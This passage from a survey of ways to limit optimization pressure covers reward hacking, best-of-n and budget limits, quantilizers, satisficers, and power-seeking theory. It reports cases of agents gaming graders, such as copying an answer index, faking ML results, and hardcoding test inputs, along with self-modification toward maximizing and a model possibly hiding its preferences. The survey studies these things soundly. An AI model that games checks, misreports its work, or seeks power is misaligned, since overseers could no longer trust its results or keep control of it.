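Reward models have similar weaknesses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained on single replies and models trained on whole conversations learned some of the same habits for exploiting the reward model, such as asking several questions in one reply. Longer tasks may allow more exploits. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model could spread an exploit over several intermediate actions, but leaves this for future work.

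Myopic training also can't guarantee that an agent has no long-term plans. A language model learns to predict one token at a time and still writes coherent paragraphs. An agent could also stumble on the first part of an exploit because that part happens to earn immediate reward, and then need only a short horizon to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for long exploits. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained myopically might still learn to optimize within its own context.

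### Task length in human time

Developers are building agents for longer tasks. The usual measure of how long a task an agent can complete is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success on a task to the time people take, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%.

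This horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. That is at least eight doublings in about three years. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview's true horizon could be much longer. As of mid-August, METR had not added a newer model.

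A time horizon doesn't directly measure search depth, $\gamma$ or episode length, and it doesn't measure how long an agent works either. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. A task that takes a person two hours might therefore take an agent only a few steps.

The measure does not count a series of independent short tasks as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier work. An agent must use earlier results to succeed at such tasks, but it might do so by choosing sensible next steps rather than planning the whole task in advance. METR's tasks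 are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clearer success criteria than most real work.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, comes closer to measuring what a model can do in a single step. It roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that models usually produce before they answer. The same researchers' earlier median prediction was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra solves nearly all of their tasks, and those tasks differ from METR's.

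A one-step horizon restricts models less if they can do more within one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA's steps must be safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They expect this to be a severe constraint for systems far more capable than people, and don't know how small the steps would have to be.

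## Limits on samples, tokens and time at inference

A trained model can do more if it draws more samples, reasons at greater length or runs for longer. Developers cap all of these, mainly because every request uses computing power. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest to analyze mathematically, because a single number, n, sets how strongly it selects.

### What n samples can reach

Best-of-n can return an output only if the model has written it in one of the n draws. If the base model writes output $y$ with probability $p$, the chance that $y$ turns up at least once in $n$ draws is

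$$1-(1-p)^n\;\le\;np.$$

An output is therefore at most $n$ times as likely as under the base model, however high its reward. The same bound holds for a behaviour that covers many outputs, with $p$ as their total probability.

The KL divergence has a limit too. Give every output a rank $u$, the share of base-model outputs that score below it. The base model's own ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ ranks falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence comes to

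$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Researchers commonly quoted this as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The calculation treats ranks as continuous, which is inaccurate when individual outputs have high probability. If a model answers "heads" or "tails" equally often and "heads" scores higher, best-of-n can at most make "heads" certain. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

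The formula gives a KL divergence of 5 nats at about 403 samples. Choosing the best of 403 samples can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to about 0.04% at most, whereas a KL budget of 5 nats alone would allow 41%. Best-of-n would need about 528,000 samples to reach 41%, even if the act outscored everything else. The cap also applies to a brilliant answer that the base model writes once in a million tries.

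In the coding task with graded scoring, an exploit wins whenever the model draws at least one:

| Samples | Correct programs | Exploits | Failing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 58.8% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| 16 | 95.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 24 | 97.2% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.0% |

Best-of-n peaks at 97%, well above the 78% that the best KL penalty achieves. It uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if an exploit scored 1.01 or a million instead of 2. But under a KL penalty, a higher score makes the exploit more likely. A small n therefore also limits the damage from heavy-tailed errors, which can make a KL budget ineffective.

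The developer can avoid the decline by picking at random among the sampled programs that pass. About 0.5% of the passing programs the developer returns are then exploits, for any n. A quantilizer, which chooses at random from a fixed top fraction of the base model's outputs, likewise keeps selection pressure constant as the number of samples grows.

A very large $n$ also adds little benefit. Each of $n+1$ independent draws is equally likely to score highest, so the selected output beats a fresh one from the base model with probability at most $n/(n+1)$. Beirami and colleagues prove this limit. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the win rate, as measured by the proxy, from 94.1% to 99.9%, but it also raises the cap on how much more likely selection can make a rare act from 16-fold to 1,000-fold.

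### When more selection lowers the true reward

The table above has the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n with reward models. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the hacking threshold. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at proxy rank $u$. Differentiating the average true reward of the selected output with respect to $n$ shows that the threshold satisfies

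$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The term in brackets is positive for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below. At 24 samples this rank is the 96th percentile, so drawing slightly more samples moves probability from outputs below that percentile to outputs above it. When the number of samples is below the threshold, this shift mostly replaces failing programs with correct ones, but above the threshold the growing share of exploits outweighs that gain.

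A fall is not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves, depending on how true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy ranking:

| True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls | Rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls | Falls | Decline from the start |

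Their claim that any bounded true reward produces one of these curves, with at most one turn, is too general. Suppose the base model in the coding task also writes an exceptionally fast correct program once in 100,000 outputs, and this program scores 3. The true reward then peaks at about 97% near 24 samples, falls to about 6% at 5,000 and rises to nearly 100% at a million. The claim holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the ranking. Without that condition, a developer can't be sure that a fall in quality will continue or that a steady rise will last.

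Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the threshold. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves the equation for $n$. It can also tune a softer rule, which draws $n$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{score}}$. This rule picks at random when $\lambda$ is zero and becomes ordinary best-of-n when $\lambda$ is very high.

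One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the relationship between proxy and true reward reversed among the highest-scoring ones. When the reversal affected the top 5%, the tuned soft rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. A second experiment used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for the true reward. The small models scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak wherever the true reward rose and then fell. Some small reward models were so poor that the best choice was not to select at all.

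HedgeTune needs the true reward only once, for calibration, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting it from a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Calibration can still fail if the sample contains no exploits, as is likely with 500 programs from the coding task. Quality then appears to improve all the way up the ranking, and the algorithm recommends as many samples as possible. The threshold also differs between tasks. If the base model wrote exploits 5% of the time and failing programs 75% of the time, the best number of samples would be seven, with a true reward of 56%.

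### Selecting more cautiously

In best-of-n, one number has two jobs. A larger n makes it more likely that the model draws a good answer, and it also makes selection favour errors in the proxy more strongly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put both effects into one bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, best-of-n falls short of a comparison policy by at most

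$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the proxy's average squared error on the base model's outputs. The coverage $C$ is small if the base model often produces the same outputs as the comparison policy. In the coding task, $C$ equals 5 for a policy that produces only correct programs.

The second term follows from the $n$-fold cap. If no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely, the average squared error can grow at most $n$-fold, and the average error can't exceed the square root of the result. In the coding task, the graded score is wrong by 2 points for one output in 1,000, so $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.004. At 250 samples the term equals 1, the largest possible loss of true reward, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang, Block and colleagues also construct problems where the loss does grow this way, so a better proof could not remove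 the term.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to two numbers. It applies a chi-squared penalty, the kind that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training, purely through the choice among samples. It aims for the policy

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws a batch of outputs and computes the cutoff from their scores. It then goes through a batch of outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight (the second factor in the formula) and returns the first it accepts.

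More samples only bring the algorithm closer to this fixed policy. For graded scoring and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.51. Failing programs get a weight of zero, correct programs 4.9 and exploits 14.9. This produces 98.5% correct programs and 1.5% exploits, even with a budget of a million draws. The algorithm needs about 15 draws on average to accept a program. The developer still has to choose $\beta$ well, because exploits rise to 10.4% when $\beta$ is 0.01 and to 100% when it is 0.001.

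Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods with four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per problem. On school mathematics, the change in accuracy relative to a small base model, Phi-3-Mini, was:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
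| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution clearly helped only with the weakest reward model. Many differences on this and two other sets of problems were within the margin of error, and the comparison favoured the new method because it used its best $\beta$ while best-of-n used a fixed, very large n. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that best-of-n is well suited to tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, and expect a larger difference where the quality of the reasoning also counts.

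### Tokens, tool calls and deadlines

Limits on reasoning tokens, tool calls and running time don't provide a bound like the $n$-fold one. An agent reacts to what it finds, so each further step can make an exploit far more likely than it was at the start. A tight limit can also leave too little room for honest work but enough for cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. In one task, an agent has to find certain records in a large service log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found the grader's index of answers and copied them in two calls. A cap of five calls would have blocked the honest solution but still allowed the exploit.

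Thaman tested 13 models with a 15-minute limit on every task. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a small machine learning pipeline. It read the script that checks submissions, saw that the script never loads the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. Its written reasoning mentioned time constraints. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behavior, and one run can't show whether the model would have done the work honestly with more time.

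Exploit rates in this benchmark ranged from 0% to 13.9% and rose when Thaman joined tasks into longer chains. Simple changes to the environment, such as putting the grader's files out of the agent's reach, cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. The same agent solved the log task legitimately once the index of answers was gone. Unlike a shorter deadline, removing the index eliminates the exploit and keeps the legitimate solution available.

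*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on larger budgets by following coding agents as they revised their work over many steps. The 30 tasks ranged from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, such as single database commands. Hidden tests combined the features in ways the task description already required. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

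Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but further steps did not close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew late in the search. The gap at the 90th percentile of runs stayed high throughout and often widened. The gap also depended heavily on how the search chose which version to develop. Always keeping the version with the best visible score held the typical gap fairly steady across agents, but it gave Codex its largest gap of the three strategies tested.

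Part of the gap between visible and hidden test results comes from agents that honestly try to combine the features and fail, since they also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. At the other extreme, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, so their results are stronger evidence that extra search doesn't repair a faulty score than that it makes agents cheat more.

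Very long runs do not necessarily end in successful exploits. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports 1,300 attempts at extremely long software tasks. Agents took some step toward an exploit in 13.8% of attempts and submitted work that bypassed the checks in 10.2%. The rate of submitted bypasses ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5. None of the 132 bypasses earned a reward, but this count includes only those the audit identified, so it would omit any that went undetected by both the checks and the audit.

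### More ability within the same cap

A better model gets further with the same number of tokens, so a fixed cap allows more optimization with each new generation of models. Whether this leads to more exploits depends on the task. On SpecBench, models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, mostly because they did better on the hidden tests. On *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where a model can pass only by using an exploit, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54.0% of one set of tasks, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

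These findings are compatible. A stronger model can build a program that an earlier one could only fake, which reduces exploits when an honest solution exists. The same skill helps it find exploits when no honest solution exists or when it still can't find one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. Thaman saw signs of such a shift in models that had almost no exploits on the standard tasks but more on harder versions.

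### Budgets measured in money

An inference cap can greatly limit what a model achieves and still be easy to lift. Suppose a model solves two of ten hard mathematics problems within a fixed budget, and three more when someone pays for further attempts, with no other change. The same cap would block an exploit that takes a similar amount of search to find, and the extra attempts could find it.

Developers set many inference caps in dollars, so the caps loosen as prices fall, even if nobody decides to raise them. If a budget pays for 16 samples per coding problem today and the price of a sample falls fivefold every year, the same budget will pay for 400 samples per problem in two years.

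| Years from now | Samples for the same money | Correct programs | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 95.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 80 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 400 | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 13.5% | 86.5% |

The model, the score and the budget stay the same in this example. A limit of 16 samples would have kept the exploits at 1.6%, but the developer would then have had to leave the savings unspent or spend them on something other than selection, such as checking the results. A token limit is less durable than a sample limit, because newer models do more with each token.

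### Optimization that carries over between calls

A limit on each call doesn't limit the total across calls. If a user runs best-of-16 fifty times and keeps the highest-scoring result, the outcome is the same as best-of-800, where 55% of the selected programs are exploits. A loop that retries until something passes also removes the limit.

Repeated calls use at least as much compute as one large call. Developers can greatly reduce that compute by training a model to write directly what best-of-n would have selected, and Beirami and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as a model fine-tuned on such outputs. If the training copies the selected distribution exactly, the next round of best-of-n starts from there. The highest rank then falls below $u$ with probability $(u^n)^n=u^{n^2}$, so two rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to best-of-256, and three rounds are equivalent to best-of-4,096.

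In the coding task, exploits rise from 1.6% after one round to 22.6% after two and 98.3% after three. The three rounds use only 48 samples per problem in total, plus training compute. Repeating rounds is analogous to resetting the reference policy under a KL penalty, because the 16-fold cap limits each round but not the total distance from the original model.

Many systems can also retain gains without changing the model's parameters, by keeping a shared prompt or memory file and saving the revisions that improve a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with training and best-of-n as three ways to optimize against the same imperfect evaluator. The comparison builds on a hypothesis by Wang and colleagues that reward hacking occurs because a single score loses information about complex human aims, and optimization then amplifies whatever the score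 leaves out.

Wahi describes a production system in which one model judged another's explanations of defects. A revised prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of accepted explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Once such a revision enters a shared prompt, it affects every later call, including calls with a strict limit on samples or tokens.

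Limits on the size of each revision don't prevent this, because many small edits can add up to a large change, and a single line can alter a model's behaviour more than a long addition does. Wahi therefore recommends recording the total change to the prompt and testing behaviour on separate examples. An advantage of text is that people can read it, compare versions and restore an earlier one.

Wahi is the sole author of this framework and ran no new experiments with language models. The production figures come from Wahi's earlier work and don't show how often prompt optimization goes wrong. The framework includes an exact calculation with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrated two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n first raised the true reward and then sharply lowered it, while a simple stand-in for prompt optimization with a tight limit avoided most of the damage. When the proxy instead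 overrated the most common output, which was worthless, the same limit did not help. The true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04 because the model already produced that output often, so exploiting it took only a small change.

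## Limits on search and limits on what the trained system pursues

The limits covered so far act on a search, either over a model's parameters during training or over outputs and plans afterwards. They don't determine what the trained system pursues. An agent whose training was stopped early can still work at its task for as long as it is allowed to run, while training to full convergence can produce a system that stops once its task is done, such as a network that perfectly sorts the list it is given.

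Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, note that reward adjusts a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Capping the reward for chests would not have limited how many keys it collected.

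### Modest or merely unable

Suppose two coding agents each fix a failing test and then stop. The first has learned to make a fix, run the tests and report the result. The second has learned to maximize the chance that the tests pass, but it lacks the skill to do more than a simple fix. The two agents behave identically until someone makes them more capable.

An evaluator could distinguish limits on search from limits on what the system pursues by leaving each agent a large unused budget after its tests pass and recording how the agent uses it. Chen and colleagues did something similar for failure by counting the steps that agents took after learning they were blocked. The evaluator could also let each agent raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9% by sacrificing something else, then increase the sacrifice to see when the agent declines. Repeating both experiments at later checkpoints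 would show whether the restraint persists through further training.

Moving the reward can also help show which kind of limit is at work. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about exploring a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room. An agent trained with it would stay there even if all the reward lay elsewhere, so its staying doesn't show that it is satisficing. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect its agents to go wherever the reward is. If a developer moves the reward and the agent doesn't follow it, the limit is probably one of ability, which a better search could remove.

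### One pink car

A threshold in a goal doesn't necessarily limit how far an agent will go to achieve it. *Mild optimization* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI can never be completely certain that the first one is pink. Its expected utility is the probability that it succeeded, so a plan with a probability of 0.9999 beats one with 0.999. If converting all reachable matter into pink cars raised that probability slightly, an agent that maximizes expected utility would do it. Pass/fail training similarly keeps rewarding a higher probability of passing.

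The conclusion depends on effort not reducing the agent's utility. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.001 after the first coat of paint, and each further check halves it. An agent that loses nothing by checking has no reason to stop. If the effort of each check lowers the agent's utility by a millionth of what the pink car is worth to it, the agent stops after nine checks. If the effort lowers it by a thousandth of that amount, the agent stops after nineteen.

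A penalty term can also cause problems. An agent that maximizes utility minus its impact on the world would try to reduce that impact to zero, down to the last decimal place, and *Mild optimization* warns that this pressure could break an impact measure with even a subtle flaw.

The argument also assumes that the agent ranks its plans and takes the best one, which Simon's house seller does not do. An agent that accepts the first plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success never compares 0.999 with 0.9999. If the first plan it considers is to paint the car, and that plan meets the threshold, it paints the car and stops. Its choice therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans. The rule permits a modest plan but doesn't require one, because an extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the threshold.

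### Satisficers that build maximizers

One acceptable plan is to hand the job to a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, starts from the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a maximizer of }U\text{ exists}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a satisficer of }U\text{ exists}].$$

A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that meets its standard, it can also meet the standard by turning itself into a maximizer and letting that agent carry out the strategy. For an agent that can modify itself, this may be the easier option. Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which others punish maximizers.

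A reader of Armstrong's post described a case where a satisficer can meet its standard only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. She would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected total to 9 and meet her standard.

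If Sally's standard were 8.5, she would not need to change. The example therefore shows that an aspiration level just out of reach can push a satisficer toward maximizing. This is a narrower conclusion than Armstrong's, which is that satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous. When an ordinary plan is good enough, becoming a maximizer is one acceptable option among many, and the satisficing rule doesn't favour it. That option becomes more likely if it takes the agent little effort. An agent that can launch other agents with one command might build a successor, which a model with fixed parameters and no tools can't do.

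What the threshold measures also matters. Another reader pointed out that a standard of 9 expected paperclips accepts a gamble with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is 10. Requiring a minimum probability of getting at least 9 paperclips would rule out that gamble.

### Counting acceptable outcomes

A satisficer could also seek power without building anything, if most of the outcomes it finds acceptable require power. In 2021, Turner and colleagues showed that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and Tadepalli then proved that a similar result holds even if the agent doesn't optimize.

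The theorem applies to decision procedures that are *retargetable*. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let the procedure take a setting such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever a setting makes it favour $A$, swapping the values of some outcomes makes it favour $B$. Suppose each setting that makes it favour $A$ can be changed in this way into $n$ different settings that make it favour $B$, and no two of the original settings lead to the same new one. Then at least $n$ times as many settings make the procedure favour $B$ as make it favour $A$. The theorem compares these numbers within each family of settings that differ only in which outcome gets which value.

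In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost now or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of six orders:

| Decision rule | Orders that favour survival | Ties | Orders that favour death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Take the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
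| Pick any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last column has the same value in every row because averaging over all six orders treats the three outcomes alike, and two of them require survival. If 500 outcomes required survival and one didn't, an agent following any of the rules would survive 99.8% of the time on average. This average depends on the proportion of outcomes that require survival, not on optimization pressure, so a satisficer survives as often as a maximizer.

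This satisficer picks at random among outcomes, which is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli contrast driving to a randomly chosen destination with turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that tries the least effortful plans first and takes the first one that is good enough, because that agent's choice depends on more than the utility of the outcomes.

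Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach many tasks. They distinguish the training process, which may be retargetable, from the trained policy, which may seek power. Their argument extends from the process to the policy only if different rewards instil different goals in the trained system, and they present this step as speculation. They also say that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

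### Which goals training is likely to produce

Thorstad objects to the 2021 theorem, though he expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. He doubts that we can learn much about an agent by reordering its values. For example, he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of orderings that favour crime without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, training doesn't draw a system's values at random from all their permutations.

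He also imagines replacing the single state that represents shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then neutralize agents by offering them a Dreamland. If sophisticated agents would see that its states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what such agents will pursue.

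Power in the theorem's sense is useful for any goal, including helping people, and an agent can keep its options open without disempowering anyone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But Tarsney thinks the idea may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

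Thorstad's first objection is a strong reason not to read the counts as probabilities, but it doesn't show that satisficing works as a safeguard. A threshold alone doesn't make a system modest, so if a satisficer turns out modest, the explanation must be its particular goals or how it comes up with plans.

### Services with a bounded job

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the opposing case in 2019. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and limited resources and time. If the objective penalizes resource use and side effects, acquiring more than the task needs is wasteful. Stronger optimization removes this waste, so a fully trained service should acquire fewer unnecessary resources than a half-trained one.

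The pink-car calculation supports Drexler's case, since even a tiny penalty per check kept the number of checks low. But the objective has to penalize the use of every resource available to the service. If it penalizes the service for using its own tokens but not for using computers it breaks into, the service has a reason to break in. Drexler's case also covers only systems with bounded jobs, and customers want agents that keep working, such as the coding tools with a goal command.

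### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, limits how selectively the agent chooses rather than limiting its task. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping the relative probabilities those actions had in the base distribution.

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $\pi_q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the distribution raises the probability of any action at most $1/q$ times. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

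$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

If people acting normally cause 10 cents of damage per task on average, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 1% causes at most $10 on average. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which actions cause damage. In the coding task under graded scoring, where the base model writes exploits 0.1% of the time, exploits make up 1% of outputs at a $q$ of 10%, 10% at a $q$ of 1%, and all of them at a $q$ of 0.1%. These shares are the largest the bound allows because the exploits rank highest.

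The bound also applies to plans for building a maximizer, so such plans stay rare if they are rare enough under the base distribution. *Mild optimization* describes this as the quantilizer's main advantage over a satisficer.

All of this protection comes from the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers whose base is uniform over outcomes, so if most outcomes require power, most of the outcomes that such a quantilizer picks can require it too. The theorem doesn't cover a base that imitates cautious people, because that base isn't uniform. But a quantilizer with that base can rarely produce excellent results that people almost never achieve.

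If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the bound weakens as the task gets longer, because each step adds another factor of $1/q$. With a $q$ of 50%, a ten-step sequence can become up to 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at $1/q$, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Agents that aim for a target

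Partly because of that computing problem, SatisfIA, a research project on what it calls aspiration-based agents, takes a different approach. In its basic design, the agent aims to make the expected value of some total equal a target. A satisficer that only needs to reach the target would still accept the maximum, but an agent that must match the target on average can't.

The agent has a model of the world that predicts the effects of its actions. Before it starts, it computes the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each state and with each action. When it has to act with a target of $E$, it picks one action that can achieve an expected total $E_{\mathrm{low}}$ at or below the target and another that can achieve $E_{\mathrm{high}}$ at or above it. If the two differ, it takes the higher one with probability

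$$p=\frac{E-E_{\mathrm{low}}}{E_{\mathrm{high}}-E_{\mathrm{low}}},$$

which makes the average equal $E$. After seeing the result, it moves its target to the same relative position in the new state's range. Because averages are linear, this preserves the expected total at every step.

In the project's example, an agent wants apples. It can walk to the market, take public transport that gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three. Walking gives between 3 and 6 apples on average, and public transport between 2 and 4. An agent with a target of 3 apples on average can walk and buy one pack, or it can take public transport and, if it arrives in time, toss a coin to decide between one pack and two. The second option leaves it with 0, 3 or 6 apples with equal probability.

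The second plan shows why matching an average isn't enough. SatisfIA's researchers give the example of an agent told to restore the climate to pre-industrial temperatures, which could meet its target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their remedy is to have the agent use other criteria, such as how much its results vary or how much it changes its surroundings, to choose among the policies that hit the target. The agent has this choice because many policies can hit a target, whereas usually only one or a few achieve a maximum.

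The researchers prove that the basic algorithm meets any feasible target if the world model predicts correctly and has finitely many states and no loops. The proof and the apple example test the algorithm's logic, but not how it behaves when the model is wrong. The project also requires developers to write the decision algorithm by hand instead of letting it emerge from training. What the system pursues would then not depend on how long training lasts, but this requirement rules out agents that consist of a single large neural network.

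### Satisfying cheap preferences

A developer who can't choose a model's goals might still be able to satisfy some of them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes satisfying unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, such as a model's preference for a high score from its grader. The developer would grant nearly all such preferences as long as nobody catches the model undermining human control.

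To find the right payment, the developer gives the model real choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome the model wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. The developer adjusts the payment until the model is roughly indifferent. If the best outcome is worth 1 to the model and the neutral one 0, the payment is then worth 0.99. Assuming that a failed rebellion earns it the neutral outcome, a model that is 90% sure of receiving the payment would rebel only if it put its chance of success above $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89%.

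This reverses the pink-car reasoning. An agent that already has nearly all it can get still gains from extra certainty, but it now has much to lose if it pursues that certainty by risky means.

Redwood Research adds several reservations. The calculation fails if the model also has ambitious goals that no small concession would satisfy. If 90% of its motives are easy to satisfy and 10% are ambitious, satisfying the easy ones could leave the ambitious ones to determine its behavior. The model might work less hard, and training it to try harder could make it harder to satisfy. It might not believe the promise. A vastly superhuman system could be confident enough of success that no such concession would deter it, so the proposal extends the period of safe cooperation, but not indefinitely.

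Redwood Research thinks the biggest obstacle at present is probably finding out what a model wants. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 could choose between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and a 90% chance of getting the cheap thing it most wanted. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. It generally denied having preferences of its own. The model had read a draft of the proposal first, and its reasoning in one attempt suggested that it thought it undesirable to admit such preferences.
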